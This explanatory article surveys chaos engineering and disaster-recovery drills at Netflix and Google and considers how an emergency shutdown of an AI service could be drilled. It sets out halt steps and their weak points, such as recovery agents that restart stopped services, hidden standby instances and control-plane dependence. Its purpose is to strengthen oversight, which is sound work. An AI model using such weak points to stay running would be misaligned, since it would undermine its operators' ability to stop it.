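# Chaos engineering and disaster-recovery drills at large technology firms, and whether AI shutdown could be drilled the same way

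## What a failover drill tests and how a halt differs

Chaos engineering is the practice of deliberately causing failures in a running computer system to learn whether the system withstands them. The name comes from engineers at Netflix. *Chaos Engineering* (Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, 2017) defines it as experimenting on a distributed system, meaning one that runs across many machines, to "build confidence in its capability to withstand turbulent conditions in production". Production is the live system that serves real users. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Facebook were doing similar things, according to the paper. In a disaster-recovery drill, which is closely related, staff practise restoring a service after a large loss, such as a data centre losing power. Google runs one every year, called DiRT.

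Chaos engineering and disaster-recovery drills both exist to keep services running. In 2026, by contrast, the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI had to stop AI systems at short notice, and there are now proposals to regularly test the ways of stopping them. Whether a stop could be drilled as routinely as the loss of a data centre depends first on what the existing drills test.

### How a service survives the loss of a part

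A chatbot with users all over the world runs on many instances, which are virtual servers that the operator rents from a cloud provider. The provider groups its data centres into availability zones, and the zones into regions. At Amazon's cloud business, AWS, a zone is one or more data centres with their own power and network connections. Each region has at least three zones, which lie up to about 100 km apart, far enough that one flood or fire should not hit two of them and close enough to copy data between them within milliseconds. TechChannel's *Understanding Availability Zones* counts 123 zones in 39 regions.

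Amazon deliberately made its regions more independent of each other than its zones are. When its engineers planned a second region, in Ireland, they considered a single worldwide network with one shared data store. They realized that errors could then spread between regions and cause very large interruptions, according to All Things Distributed's *Looking back at 10 years of compartmentalization at AWS* (2018).

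Suppose the chatbot runs in Virginia, Oregon and Ireland. Each region answers 300 questions a second and can handle 500. If an instance fails, the load balancer (the software that distributes requests) sends its questions to other instances. If the whole Ireland region fails, the operator redirects its traffic to Virginia and Oregon. Moving work from a failed part to a healthy one so that the service continues is called failover. Virginia and Oregon now get 450 questions a second each, and users notice at most a brief interruption.

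If each region had been able to handle only 400, the failover would have made things worse. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter on running large services, describes a similar case. A cluster of servers handles 1,000 requests a second. When a neighbouring cluster fails, the load rises to 1,200. The servers run short of resources and start to crash, and the cluster ends up answering well under 1,000. The load balancer then sends the surplus to other clusters, and the whole service can go down within a couple of minutes.

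The distinction between the control plane and the data plane matters for halts. The control plane is the software that configures, starts, stops and directs the machines, while the running instances belong to the data plane. Control planes are complicated and fail more often, so AWS builds its instances to keep running without one. It also advises customers to have spare instances running in advance, because a recovery plan that has to launch new ones depends on the control plane when it may be failing. Spare zones help little if they all depend on the same control plane. theCUBE Research reported that in the AWS outage of October 2025, even well-made multi-zone designs gave no protection against a failure in the control plane and address system (DNS) that the zones shared.

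### Why recovery code fails when it is needed

The spare parts have to work, and so does everything that brings them into use. In *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?*, Gunawi, Hao and colleagues (2016) used news stories and company reports on 597 outages at 32 internet services between 2009 and 2015 to find out why services full of spares still went down. For a failover to succeed, the system must notice the failure, the failover code must switch correctly, and the backup must work. They found failures at every step. Certificates expired without anyone noticing. Failover code did not start the backup generators. In one case a failover to another data centre did work, but the caches there, which store copies of frequently used data, were empty, and the resulting flood of requests hit the database behind them. The sample can't show how often such failures happen, because the public reports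 gave no cause for 355 of the 597 outages.

Recovery code is worse than other code mostly because it hardly ever runs. Candea and Fox (2003) pointed out in *Crash-Only Software* that it must work flawlessly in situations that seldom occur and that developers cannot easily simulate. Google's engineers write that "the code path you never use is the code path that (often) doesn't work". When recovery code goes wrong, it can do more damage than the original fault. Guo, McDirmid and colleagues warn in *Failure Recovery* that it can copy a small failure from machine to machine until the entire service is down.

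Meanwhile, the system around the recovery code keeps changing, so a successful drill is evidence about the system as it was at the time. Basiri and colleagues reported that Netflix engineers changed code and settings hundreds of times a day, and concluded that confidence in a test result declines as the result ages.

They also cited a finding that 92% of catastrophic system failures came from incorrect handling of non-fatal errors. The original study is narrower than that suggests. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) examined five widely used programs that store or process data across many machines: Cassandra, HBase, HDFS, Hadoop MapReduce and Redis. The projects' bug trackers listed 17,216 failures. The researchers kept severe ones from 2010 or later, filtered out those that seemed to come from testing, and drew 198 at random. Two people investigated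 each failure separately before agreeing on a diagnosis, and the team reproduced 73 of the failures by hand.

Of the 198 failures, 48 were catastrophic, meaning all or most users lost normal access to the system. In 44 of these, the software correctly reported a survivable error, but the code for handling it did the wrong thing. In HDFS, for instance, a handler meant to shut down a storage machine if its software version did not match also caught every other kind of error. One glitch in the central server therefore made every storage machine switch itself off. Similarly crude mistakes, including handlers that did nothing or contained only a "TODO" note, accounted for 35% of the catastrophic failures. In another 23%, any test that ran the faulty lines even once would have exposed the bug. Only a quarter of the less severe failures involved bad error handling.

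The 92% is thus a share of 48 failures in five programs, not of all outages, and bug trackers tend to miss configuration mistakes. Yuan and colleagues give a margin of error of 6.9 percentage points for the full sample of 198, and the same calculation gives about twice that for a subset of 48. The result is still far too lopsided for sampling error to explain.

The study's support for chaos engineering is less clear. It found that 77% of all the failures could be reproduced with a unit test, a small automatic check of one piece of code, and that 98% needed no more than three machines. It recommended starting from each error handler and working backwards to a test that triggers it. The researchers suspected that this would find more bugs than random fault injection (causing chosen failures, such as a dead server or a delay, from outside). The Netflix engineers were concerned with bugs that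 arise between services. In one of their examples, a server returns a momentary error, a cache stores it by mistake, and other users then get the stored error. Netflix could not build a full copy of its system to test for such bugs. The two positions are compatible, but they imply that a team should test its error handlers on a laptop before it tries shutting down a region, because it would learn little from the larger drill until then.

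Software for AI services has the same weakness. *FailureAtlas* (2026) catalogues faults in the gateways that pass requests to several language-model providers. In one fault, an error path lacks its clean-up step, so it never releases its share of a rate limit and the gateway gets permanently stuck.

### Five grades of exercise

Exercises differ in how much of the real system they involve. The common kinds appear below from least to most realistic, each with the loss of the chatbot's Irish region as the emergency.

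| Exercise | What the staff do | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Document review | Read the recovery plan; check names, phone numbers and commands | Whether any of the commands work |
| Tabletop exercise | Talk through the loss of Ireland, each in their own role | Whether the software behaves as everyone in the room expects |
| Test copy | Shut down a region in a replica with simulated users | Anything in which the replica differs from production |
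| Live test on a small share | Make Ireland unreachable for, say, 1% of its users | Overload, because so little traffic moves |
| Live test of a whole site | Move all of Ireland's users to Virginia and Oregon | Extra damage in a real disaster, such as lost data |

The blast radius, the share of users or systems that a test can harm, is zero for the first three and grows quickly after that. Engineers limit it by running the test as an experiment. Basiri and colleagues describe one for the Netflix feature that remembers where a viewer stopped watching. Engineers would split a small percentage of users into two groups and make every request to that feature fail for one group, while the other gets normal service. They would compare how many videos each group starts per second. This rate is their steady state, a measurable output that indicates the system is working normally, and they expect it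 to be about equal in both groups.

Even a test of a whole site is partly simulated. Netflix rented its servers from Amazon and could not switch off an Amazon region, so its monthly exercise redirected users as if a region had failed.

Drills differ in how much warning staff get. *Principles of Antifragile Software* (Monperrus, 2017) distinguishes game days, when staff inject faults on a set date and under full control, from automatic fault injection at any moment. Chaos Monkey, the Netflix program that kills instances at random, falls in between because engineers know it runs during working hours but not which instance it will kill next. An announced drill mostly tests the technical systems, while a surprise drill also tests whether the alarm reaches anyone and whether that person believes it. Monperrus traces the idea of testing in production to a 1975 proposal to put fake "ghost planes"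 into a live air traffic control system and see whether they landed safely.

### The steps of a halt

A halt mechanism consists of the technical controls and human authority that together stop a service from running. If the chatbot began revealing users' private conversations to strangers, the operator would need to take seven steps to shut it off everywhere.

1. **Detect.** A dead region produces errors that any monitor can pick up. A chatbot that leaks conversations answers promptly, and every availability chart looks fine.
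2. **Decide.** Somebody with the authority to do so has to accept an outage for all users, perhaps on thin evidence.
3. **Issue the order.** The order has to reach all three regions. If it travels through the control plane, the very property that AWS builds in for reliability gets in the way, because instances keep running when the power to change or delete them is impaired.
4. **Stop the processes.** Candea and Fox want the off switch entirely outside the component, so that it works without any of the component's own code. Turning off the virtual machine is an example. Pressing the switch twice should do no harm.
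5. **Revoke access.** Customers and other programs hold keys to the chatbot, and the chatbot may hold keys to other systems. Candea and Fox propose leases, permissions that lapse unless the holder renews them. A watchdog program ends any computation that fails to renew, so that a process can stop even if no order ever reaches it.
6. **Confirm that nothing still runs.** One of the failures that Yuan and colleagues studied shows how tedious this can get. After a rare restart of the program that manages jobs in MapReduce, the jobs hung, and a user had to log in to each of 4,000 machines to kill the leftovers.
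7. **Restart.** Users who have been waiting all come back together. Google gives the example of a service that copes with 10,000 requests a second and has collapsed under overload. If only a tenth of its servers are healthy, traffic must drop to about 1,000 a second before the service can recover. Gunawi and colleagues found a service that came back from an outage and promptly went down again as millions of users reconnected.

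Candea and Fox designed for ordinary internet software inside a single data centre. Their switches and leases look like sensible parts for a larger halt mechanism, but their paper provides no evidence that such a mechanism works across three regions.

### Opposite measures of success

A failover drill succeeds when users notice nothing. A halt succeeds when the service stops.

In a drill for the loss of Ireland, the chatbot's operators watch the number of answers per second, which was 900 beforehand, and hope it stays steady. In a halt, the number should fall to zero and stay there. Zero is necessary but not sufficient, because the number covers only answers that users receive. It would not reveal a background job that was still copying conversations to another server. The operators also need to check, from inside the system, what is still running and which keys still work.

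A halt also leaves less room for error than a failover. Most operators would be satisfied with a failover that saved 99% of the traffic, but a halt that stopped 99% of the chatbot's instances would leave the rest leaking conversations. Failed halts are also harder to notice, because users complain when a service goes down but don't report one that is still running when they expected it to be shut off.

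Worse, the two mechanisms can work against each other. The design by Candea and Fox includes a recovery agent that restarts any component that has stopped responding. A service needs this after an ordinary crash, but during a halt the agent would restart the chatbot. The operators must first switch off the agent and any failover rule that would send Ireland's users to Virginia when the Ireland site stops responding.

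A successful failover drill barely disrupts users, which is a large part of why a company can run one every month. Halting the whole chatbot, even successfully, leaves every user without the service until the halt ends. The operators could avoid some of this disruption by combining the two drills. They would move Ireland's users to the other regions, then halt everything in Ireland and check that it is really off. That would test the off switch, the keys and the search for leftovers with little disruption to users. It would not test an order to all three regions at once, a restart with no healthy region to carry the load, or the decision to take the chatbot away from its users.

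## Netflix: from killing single servers to evacuating a region

Netflix can move all the users of one region to other regions within minutes, but its drills began with single servers. The company started moving to Amazon's cloud in 2008, as Fortune (2016) reported, and its rented servers sometimes disappeared without warning. Engineers were slow to respond when this happened in the middle of the night. According to TechHQ's *How Netflix pioneered Chaos Engineering*, they then wondered what would happen if servers failed during business hours instead, often enough that nobody could ignore it.

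### Chaos Monkey

The program they wrote is called Chaos Monkey. It works like this:

1. During working hours on a weekday, the program picks an instance at random from those serving real users.
2. It terminates the instance without warning the team that runs it.
3. The remaining instances take over the requests, and Amazon's automatic scaling system starts a replacement.
4. If users notice anything, the engineers are at their desks to repair the damage and then the weakness behind it.

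In July 2011 Netflix's blog post *The Netflix Simian Army* compared this to puncturing your own tyre in the driveway every Sunday afternoon. You would find out whether the spare has air in it and whether you remember how to change a wheel, before you get a flat on the motorway at night in the rain. The exercise would be expensive with real tyres, but it costs almost nothing in the cloud.

Netflix knew that some of its applications could not survive the loss of an instance. In a report on Chaos Monkey's public release, SiliconANGLE (2012) quoted the company as saying it wanted people around to fix such cases and learn from them.

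Chaos Monkey mainly changed what engineers built. Because a team could lose a server on any day, it couldn't put off making its service robust. Basiri and colleagues wrote in *Chaos Engineering* that everyone at Netflix came to design routinely for the loss of an instance. That is Netflix's own judgement, and they gave no before-and-after figures to support it.

Josh Evans, then Netflix's director of operations engineering, listed some lessons in *Embracing Failure*, a set of slides from about 2014. One was that "state is problematic", because if an instance holds the only copy of something, such as a user's unfinished session, that copy is lost when the instance fails. Another was that automatic replacement works, though operators would have to switch it off before a halt. Evans also concluded that surviving the loss of one instance was not enough.

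### Chaos Gorilla and the loss of a zone

In April 2011 Netflix admitted that it did not simulate the loss of a whole availability zone, and so had not built its systems to handle one automatically. Staff already called the missing test Chaos Gorilla. By July the company described Chaos Gorilla as part of a "Simian Army" of programs, some of which would add delays or shut down badly configured instances, but it conceded that much of the army was still an aspiration. Someone signing as Tony later quoted the April admission on a network operators' mailing list and remarked that Chaos Gorilla hadn't quite matured.

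On 29 June 2012 a storm cut the power to one of Amazon's zones on the US east coast. Power returned after 20 minutes, but Netflix was down for about three hours across the Americas. *Lessons Netflix Learned From The AWS Storm* (Orzell and Tseitlin, 2012) explains why. One of Netflix's internal services keeps a list of which servers are running. If a large share of them seem to fail at once, the service treats this as a network fault and stops removing servers from the list until someone has investigated. This time the servers really had failed, but they stayed on the list, so requests kept going to them and hung instead of failing quickly. Each hanging request occupied one of the limited number of threads a program has for handling work, until hardly any were free and most services stopped responding. Amazon's load balancers were also slow to recover.

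A safeguard against one kind of failure had made another kind much worse. Orzell and Tseitlin noted that Chaos Gorilla "was built for exactly this purpose". They wrote that the outage showed the need for more tools and more uses for the existing ones, but did not say how often Chaos Gorilla had run before the storm. Two parts of the design held up. European users noticed nothing because they were in another region, and Cassandra, the database Netflix spread over all its zones, lost a third of its machines in the region without losing data.

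The zone tests that Evans described exposed a whole series of assumptions that nobody had written down:

- Some applications could not call services in other zones.
- Some timeouts, the limits on how long a program waits for an answer, did not fit together. A caller gave up and used its fallback (a simpler substitute answer) when it should have tried another zone.
- A "preservation mode" in the software that makes requests blocked the failover. It sounds much like the safeguard that misfired in June 2012.
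- Load balancers and caches held on to old connections.
- Not every group of servers had been enlarged to take the extra load.

Netflix responded by making the test easier. Engineers carefully took a zone's instances off the list and moved its traffic in stages, instead of cutting the zone off. Evans called this a change from "zone outage to zone evacuation". Evacuation is useful practice, but it leaves out the suddenness that had caused most of the trouble in June. Evans expected true outage simulations to resume soon, but it is unclear whether they did. Hochstein (2018), in *What I've learned doing chaos at Netflix*, recalled that only Chaos Monkey was in use when he joined.

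### Chaos Kong and the loss of a region

After another Amazon outage in the autumn of 2012, Edberg and Tseitlin (2012) reported that Netflix had come through "quite well". Around Christmas that year, Amazon's load balancers failed across its eastern US region, and no traffic to that region reached Netflix's services for seven hours. Spare zones did not help because the load balancers served all of them. Netflix then expanded to three regions and reserved enough capacity to absorb the loss of any one.

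Netflix runs a monthly exercise called Chaos Kong, which redirects users as if a region had failed. Charts in Netflix's *Chaos Engineering Upgraded* (2015) show video starts per second falling to nearly zero in the evacuated region and rising in the others. If all goes well, the total follows its usual curve.

Evans's verdict on the early exercises was "It works!", but engineers had to switch off predictive scaling during a failover, presumably because it sizes each region for its normal traffic, and set the number of instances from the previous day's counts. He also noted that the exercise moves users in stages, whereas a real failure may hit them all at once, and that it doesn't reproduce "split brain", in which two parts of a system lose contact and each carries on as if it were in charge.

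Ramanujam (2018), in *How Netflix does failovers in 7 minutes flat*, described the steps and how his team sped them up:

| Step | Original method | Faster method |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the trouble | Compare a region's video starts with the day and week before | The same |
| Enlarge the healthy regions | Start new instances and wait, about 35 minutes | Add instances that are already running, about 4 minutes |
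| Forward traffic | Send a trickle from the troubled region, then more and more | Left out |
| Redirect users | Change the internet address records to point to healthy regions | The same |
| Total | About 45 minutes on a good day | 7 minutes |

Most of the 45 minutes was spent waiting for new instances to start and become ready. Netflix was already paying for reserve capacity, so the team began keeping part of it running as hot standby, with software loaded but no users. That alone would have cut the total to about 14 minutes. Because enough capacity was available immediately, engineers also no longer had to move traffic gradually to give automatic scaling time to react, which saved most of the remaining time. According to Ramanujam, the change added nothing to the infrastructure bill.

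The original forwarding step depended on software in the troubled region that receives requests from users' devices. That works when the fault is a bad software update, but it is less reliable when the whole region is down. The standby instances would also complicate a halt, because anyone trying to confirm that nothing is still running would have to know to look for them. To keep them from distorting the normal charts, the team blocked them from reporting measurements and kept them off the list of available servers.

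The exercise also made failovers routine for staff. Blohowiak (2018), in *Availability, Latency, and Cost*, recalled that a failover used to require all hands and involve vice presidents. By 2018, it usually ended with a short email saying that all was well.

This routine covers the loss of one region. If video starts fall in several regions at once, Ramanujam wrote, "we're out of luck", because Netflix has the capacity to evacuate only one. Netflix therefore releases new software one region at a time. It also avoids a failover when the problem, such as a flood of hostile traffic, would follow users to their new region.

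### Did the drills help on 20 September 2015?

Netflix's best-known evidence for its drills comes from a real Amazon outage. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* reports that at 2:19 a.m. Pacific time a brief network fault in the eastern US region disrupted some of the servers behind DynamoDB, an Amazon database service. The servers then queried an internal directory to find out which data they were responsible for. The directory responded too slowly, so the servers took themselves out of service and kept retrying. By 2:37 the error rate for customers was rising toward about 55%.

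Amazon's engineers tried to give the directory more capacity, but it was too overloaded to process their commands. At 5:06 they decided to pause requests to it. This allowed them to add capacity, and the database was largely working again at 7:10. A plan to halt a service by sending it a command may fail for the same reason if the service is overloaded.

More than 20 other Amazon services depended on DynamoDB and failed along with it. Auto Scaling, the service that launches and removes instances, returned many errors until 7:10 and ran with delays until 10:52, but existing instances kept working.

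Netflix said it had a "brief availability blip" in the region but avoided significant harm because its Chaos Kong exercises had prepared it. A spokesman made a similar claim to Heath (2015), whose *AWS outage* reported that Netflix had quickly redirected traffic to an unaffected region. Some users clearly lost service. Darrow (2015), in *Amazon cloud snafu impacts Netflix, other sites on Sunday*, wrote on the day of the outage that some people apparently could not watch, although Netflix worked for her. The following February, Fortune called the incident a temporary outage for some customers.

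It is hard to establish how long Netflix's disruption lasted. Cameron (2018), in *How Netflix Adopted the New Mindset of Software Failure as the Rule*, put it at "just a few minutes of downtime" but gave no measurements. Amazon's account does not mention Netflix. Netflix was probably still using the 45-minute failover in 2015. If so, it is hard to believe that users whose requests were failing outright lost service for only a few minutes. The region may still have been half working, with most users there getting through. Nobody outside Netflix can tell without the chart of video starts for that morning.

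Even if the interruption was short, the drills may not be the reason. Sites such as IMDb, Airbnb and Tinder, which had trouble for hours, aren't a fair comparison. Cameron, drawing on an article by the software engineer Cornelia Davis, noted that IMDb ran in a single zone, whereas Netflix ran in several regions. A company with one region can't move its traffic to another, however often it drills. Netflix had paid for other regions, and Adrian Cockcroft, a former architect at the company, said on Twitter that keeping the data in several regions added about 25% to costs. Isolating the effect of the drills would require comparing Netflix with a company that had the same spare regions but no practice in using them.

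Still, I would not dismiss the claim, and Netflix's own history is the reason.

In June 2012, Netflix had spare zones and a program for testing them, but details it hadn't tested kept the service down for three hours. The early region exercises found faults in the scaling settings that would have surfaced in a real failover. The drills probably helped, but one outage with no published measurements isn't enough to tell how much.

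### The four principles

By 2015 people inside Netflix meant quite different things by "chaos", and the team set out to define it. Not everyone was impressed. Hochstein quoted a reviewer who rejected a proposed workshop at a 2016 software engineering conference on the grounds that accepting it would pretty much endorse the topic. The definition that Basiri and colleagues settled on has four principles:

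1. **Build a hypothesis around steady-state behaviour.** Engineers predict that video starts per second will hold up despite the failure. They also watch processor load and response times, and may stop early if these look bad, but the hypothesis concerns what users experience.
2. **Vary real-world events.** Past outages are an obvious source. Netflix's list included dead instances, slow or failed requests between services, and the loss of a region.
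3. **Run experiments in production.** Even if Netflix could copy its whole system, simulated users would not behave quite like real ones.
4. **Automate experiments to run continuously.** This keeps the results up to date as the system changes.

Netflix engineers predicted that users would go on starting videos normally for an hour or so if Subscriber, a service that handles logins among other things, was struggling. To test this, they delayed Subscriber's requests to its main cache by 30 milliseconds, first for 20% of the traffic and then for 50%. At 50%, contrary to the prediction, video starts departed from normal. The engineers made several changes, including a smaller pool of threads in a service that calls Subscriber, and later experiments confirmed that the system had become sturdier.

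### Failing one feature for 1% of users

Netflix consists of hundreds of small services, and most are not essential for watching a video. If the service that picks personal recommendations fails, the fallback might be a list of currently popular titles. But a fallback can also make a failure worse, as in an example from *A Platform for Automating Chaos Experiments* (Basiri, Blohowiak and colleagues, 2016). Service A normally calls B, which calls C. C becomes overloaded and returns errors, and B passes them on because its fallback is broken. A's fallback is to call C directly, so C gets even more requests and collapses.

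To find such faults the team built the Chaos Automation Platform, or ChAP. The same paper describes an early version, with which an imaginary engineer chooses to divert 0.3% of requests, half to a group with an injected fault and half to a control group. Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues (2019), in *Automating chaos experiments in production*, went through a later version using the bookmarks service, which remembers where a viewer stopped watching. In their example, 180 servers run the service that calls bookmarks. The experiment has six steps:

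1. An engineer specifies that calls to bookmarks should fail.
2. ChAP creates two small copies of the 180-server cluster. Each is 1% of the original size, which rounds to two servers.
3. The front door randomly assigns 1% of active users to one copy and another 1% to the other.
4. It labels every request from the first group with an instruction to fail any call to bookmarks. The control group's requests carry no such instruction.
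5. ChAP compares how many videos each group starts, and also compares the errors, response times and processor load of the two pairs of servers.
6. It sends the users back to the normal servers, deletes the copies, and runs a statistical test on the results.

If the fallback works, people in the first group lose their place in a film but can still watch it. A fault that exhausts a server's memory or threads is easier to see in the two-server copies than across 180 machines, where it would cause only a faint change.

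Several limits keep the damage small. Experiments run only on weekdays between 9 a.m. and 5 p.m. Together they may affect at most 5% of the traffic in any region, and none may run during a failover. ChAP also stops an experiment automatically if it detects too much harm to users. Netflix's usual monitoring data was about five minutes old, too old to stop an experiment quickly, so the team added a separate feed that counts successful and failed video starts every second.

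### Choosing what to break

Engineers at first had to set up their own ChAP experiments, and only a few teams did so regularly. Offering teams advice did little to change that. Evans had met the same reluctance earlier, when some teams opted out of a program that injected delays. Basiri, Hochstein and colleagues thought that experimenting on live users is complicated however simple the controls are.

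The team therefore built Monocle, a service that designs experiments and runs them without waiting for someone to volunteer. It first collects the settings of every dependency, meaning every point where one service relies on another. This step exposed errors without any experiment. In one example, a program gave up after 1,000 milliseconds on a call that could take up to 4,000 with its retries.

Monocle then ranks the possible experiments with two formulas:

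*criticality = type × traffic × (1 + retries) × connections*

*priority = criticality × safety × experiment weight*

The type is 1 for a plain call to another service and 100 for a wrapper, the code around a call that supplies the timeout and the fallback. Traffic is 0 if less than 0.1% of incoming requests use the dependency, 10 if less than 1% do, 100 if less than 10% do, and 1,000 otherwise. Connections are the number of calls in a wrapper, or the number of wrappers around a call. Safety is +1 or −1. The weight is 3 for an outright failure, 2 for a delay just short of the timeout, and 1 for a delay that exceeds it.

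Suppose 20% of requests use the wrapper around bookmarks, which contains one call with one retry. Its criticality is 100 × 1,000 × 2 × 1 = 200,000. A failure experiment has a priority of 200,000 × 1 × 3 = 600,000, and an experiment that adds a delay just short of the timeout has a priority of 400,000, so Monocle runs the failure experiment first. If the wrapper had no fallback, its safety would be −1 instead of 1 and the failure experiment's priority would be −600,000. Monocle would not run it, because it runs only experiments with positive priorities.

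Under that rule, a dependency used by fewer than one request in a thousand gets zero for traffic, so its score is zero and Monocle never tests it. This is a sensible way for a video service to spend effort, but it excludes the rarely used code that is most likely to be broken, which would include an emergency off switch.

Monocle found several badly set timeouts, and some services turned out to be more important to the business than their owners had intended. In one experiment it added about 900 milliseconds to a call. The default pool of ten threads can handle 200 calls a second if each takes 50 milliseconds, but only about 11 if each takes 900. The calling program's threads all ended up waiting, and the program began serving fallbacks to everyone. The remedy was a shorter timeout.

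Even with automation, a member of the central team had to check each apparent weakness by hand, which was slow and tedious. Service teams would have stopped trusting the results if they had received too many false alarms. The central team had one to four engineers during the roughly three years it took to build the platform. The team's paper doesn't estimate how many outages the experiments prevented.

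### What the experiments missed

The most instructive failure involved a service that had passed its test. Engineers had made calls to it return errors, and the rest of Netflix coped well. In a later incident, none of the service's servers appeared in the directory that other services use to find them. The calling services could handle an error from a server, but not finding no server to call. ChAP could produce only one type of error at each point, so the experiment had tested only one way for the service to fail.

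Other gaps came from where ChAP injects faults. Basiri, Blohowiak and colleagues noted that the first version could act only on requests that began with a user's device, not on the calls services make to each other while starting up. Evans had already found startup to be a weak point, and a restart after a full halt would consist largely of these startup calls.

Small groups of users are also hard to protect. Suppose one brand of television accounts for 0.5% of viewers, and a fault stops all of them from watching. If each group in the experiment would normally start 10,000 videos, the group exposed to the fault loses about 50. Chance can easily make the two totals differ by 140, so the fault stays hidden. Netflix could have included more owners of that television, but it was reluctant to expose them to more risk. Error counts are more sensitive, but a single device that fails repeatedly can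 distort them, and the team had to raise the error threshold for the automatic stop substantially. An AI shutdown would need much finer measurement, because even a tiny fraction left running matters.

Netflix has changed its practice since these accounts and may no longer run Chaos Kong monthly. AWS (2022), introducing a talk about Netflix, said chaos engineering had grown into "infrastructure experimentation". *Techniques Netflix Uses to Weather Significant Demand Shifts* (Lynch, March 2025) describes a control plane that runs in four active regions, with thousands of services and tens of thousands of caches and databases. The load on them can change by several orders of magnitude within minutes. The fourth region makes an evacuation easier because, if traffic is spread evenly, losing one of four regions adds 33% to the load on each of the others, compared with 50% when losing one of three.

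## Google: the annual disaster exercise and the emergency off switch

Google's annual exercise, Disaster Recovery Testing (DiRT), also tests what happens when the people who know a system best are out of reach, whereas Netflix runs its exercises during working hours, with engineers at their desks. The engineers who keep Google's services running founded DiRT in 2006, and it began with role-playing exercises about disasters, according to O'Reilly's *Google DiRT*.

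Kripa Krishnan, who took over the programme a year later, gave the first public account of it in *Weathering the Unexpected* (2012). It describes several days in which staff across the company deal with failures that Google has caused on purpose, many of them in live systems. Tom Limoncelli, a Google engineer, called the exercise "the week of hell" in a 2012 post on his blog Everything Sysadmin, *Weathering the Unexpected by Kripa Krishnan, Google*.

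### How the exercise works

Two teams run DiRT. The technical team designs the major tests, causes the larger outages and watches for unexpected damage. The coordination team schedules the tests so that they don't conflict. During the exercise both teams sit in a command centre, where they keep track of every test in progress. A test goes roughly like this:

1. A team writes the test, along with a plan to revert it, meaning to undo the failure if things go wrong.
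2. Technical experts from different parts of the company review both.
3. If nobody has tried such a test before, the team can first run it in a sandbox, an isolated test copy.
4. The testers cause the failure, often without notice. They may also bar key staff, experts and managers from helping.
5. If the test does unforeseen damage, experts in the command centre revert it or repair the fault.
6. Teams fix the weaknesses they found. Krishnan considers a test almost worthless if they don't.

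Barring the experts from the exercise shows whether their knowledge is written down or only in their heads. Even a small test can expose gaps. In Limoncelli's fictionalized sidebar to Krishnan's article, a tester phones an engineer and asks him to restore a database from its backup. One command in the instructions turns out to need extra parameters, and the database has outgrown the space available for restoring it.

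At first, only the teams behind Google's main public services took part in DiRT, and their tests had to be safe and cause no disruption. Krishnan admits that some of these tests were not very useful, but they got teams involved. The first major outage the testers caused was in the servers that store Google's source code, and it exposed several critical functions that had no copy elsewhere. Google fixed these before moving on to a simulated earthquake.

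Krishnan thinks teams should test routine, single failovers continuously and save the yearly DiRT exercise for failures that involve several systems and teams. Recovering from the loss of a data centre may take a series of failovers in a particular order. If one basic service, such as the system that looks up network addresses, fails to switch over, the failovers that come after it can't finish. An AI developer could divide halt drills in the same way. Each team would regularly switch off its own service, and the yearly exercise would test an order to stop them all.

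### Why a service may declare failure but not success

A team that already knows its service would fail a test can say so in advance, and Google leaves the service out. Krishnan says services can "prefail" in this way, but a team cannot exempt its service by saying that it would pass.

The rule excuses a team that expects to fail, because causing an outage to confirm a weakness the team has already admitted would hurt users and teach nobody anything. Teams that expect to pass still need the test. The exercise exists because such predictions are often wrong, as Netflix engineers found when they slowed down Subscriber.

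Krishnan told Claburn (2013), in *Google Vs. Zombies*, that the number of exempt applications at Google had been declining and that hardly any remained. Exemptions therefore do not seem to have become a way to avoid testing forever.

The rule would need some care in a halt drill. If a team says it could stop its AI service but would need two days to restart it, exempting the service from a live test is reasonable while the team works on the restart. If the team says a stop order would not reach every copy of the service, the exemption still spares users a pointless outage, but the company now knows it is running something it can't switch off. That fault is more urgent than a missing backup, which might wait until the next quarter.

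### The Bay Area earthquake

To simulate an earthquake near its headquarters in Mountain View, Google took down a data centre in the area that housed many of its internal systems. Several services turned out to exist only there. Some teams moved their services to the computers on their desks, but these failovers were useless because the testers had also disconnected the Mountain View campus.

The outage then broke the login systems in ways many people had not expected, and most teams could not get into their workstations. The engineers realized that nobody could work and decided to have dinner at the same time, which overwhelmed the cafés.

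Offices elsewhere were supposed to take over from Mountain View, and some had the expertise to do it. But engineers first had to redirect the alerts to those offices, and the system for doing that depended on something the "earthquake" had knocked out, so the people who could have repaired the services might not have known that anything was wrong.

A system that tracked internal approvals did fail over successfully, so it would have passed a purely technical test. But the system was useless because the only people who could approve anything important or change the list of approvers were in Mountain View.

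The same thing could happen to a halt mechanism. Its technical controls may work perfectly while the one executive who can authorize their use is on a plane, and nobody else has the power to name a deputy. A halt drill could borrow Google's method and bar that executive from taking part.

### Phones, fuel and executives

Google's drills exposed problems in its emergency communications plan that nobody could have noticed until people had solved the earlier ones. In the first DiRT exercise, only one person found the written plan and joined the right conference call. In the next drill, more than 100 people tried to join, and the organizers discovered that the line could hold only 40. On another call, somebody put the line on hold, which played music to everyone else, and there was no way to remove that caller.

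Another test simulated a long power cut at a data centre. To keep the site running on generators, staff had to buy a large amount of diesel without the usual approvers at headquarters. Google had an emergency spending process for this, but the staff didn't know where to find it. Instead, they found an employee willing to put the six-digit bill on his own credit card.

That solution was an odd kind of failure because it might have worked, but it depended on one person's generosity and credit limit. Krishnan concluded that having a document about how something should work does not mean anyone will use it, or that it will work if they do.

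Google has also tested its executives during DiRT. After an alert, some of the most senior ones joined a conference call within 15 minutes and began making decisions. Krishnan told Claburn that they thought of their users first, but she didn't describe the decisions, so it is unclear whether they had to consider taking a service away from those users. That would be the hardest part of an AI shutdown, and a habit of putting users first could make executives hesitate.

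Real disasters exposed problems that the exercises had missed. When Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, Google's technical systems coped well, but employees whose homes had flooded or lost power or internet access overwhelmed the people managing the incident with questions. Krishnan said Google found many gaps and realized that some of its planned solutions were contrived. In a later exercise, the testers bombarded the incident managers with emails from imaginary stranded employees asking whether the company would pay for their flights, and this time the managers coped.

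### What DiRT costs

The exercise involves hundreds of engineers and operations staff over several days. Business Insider described a core group of ten engineers who strike without warning. Krishnan acknowledged that DiRT had caused accidental outages and in some cases lost revenue, but gave no amounts.

*Emergency Response*, a chapter in Google's book on running reliable services, describes a disaster test that went wrong. Engineers planned to block access to a test database, one of about a hundred parts of a larger database system, to find out what depended on it. Within minutes of the test starting, users inside and outside Google could not reach important systems.

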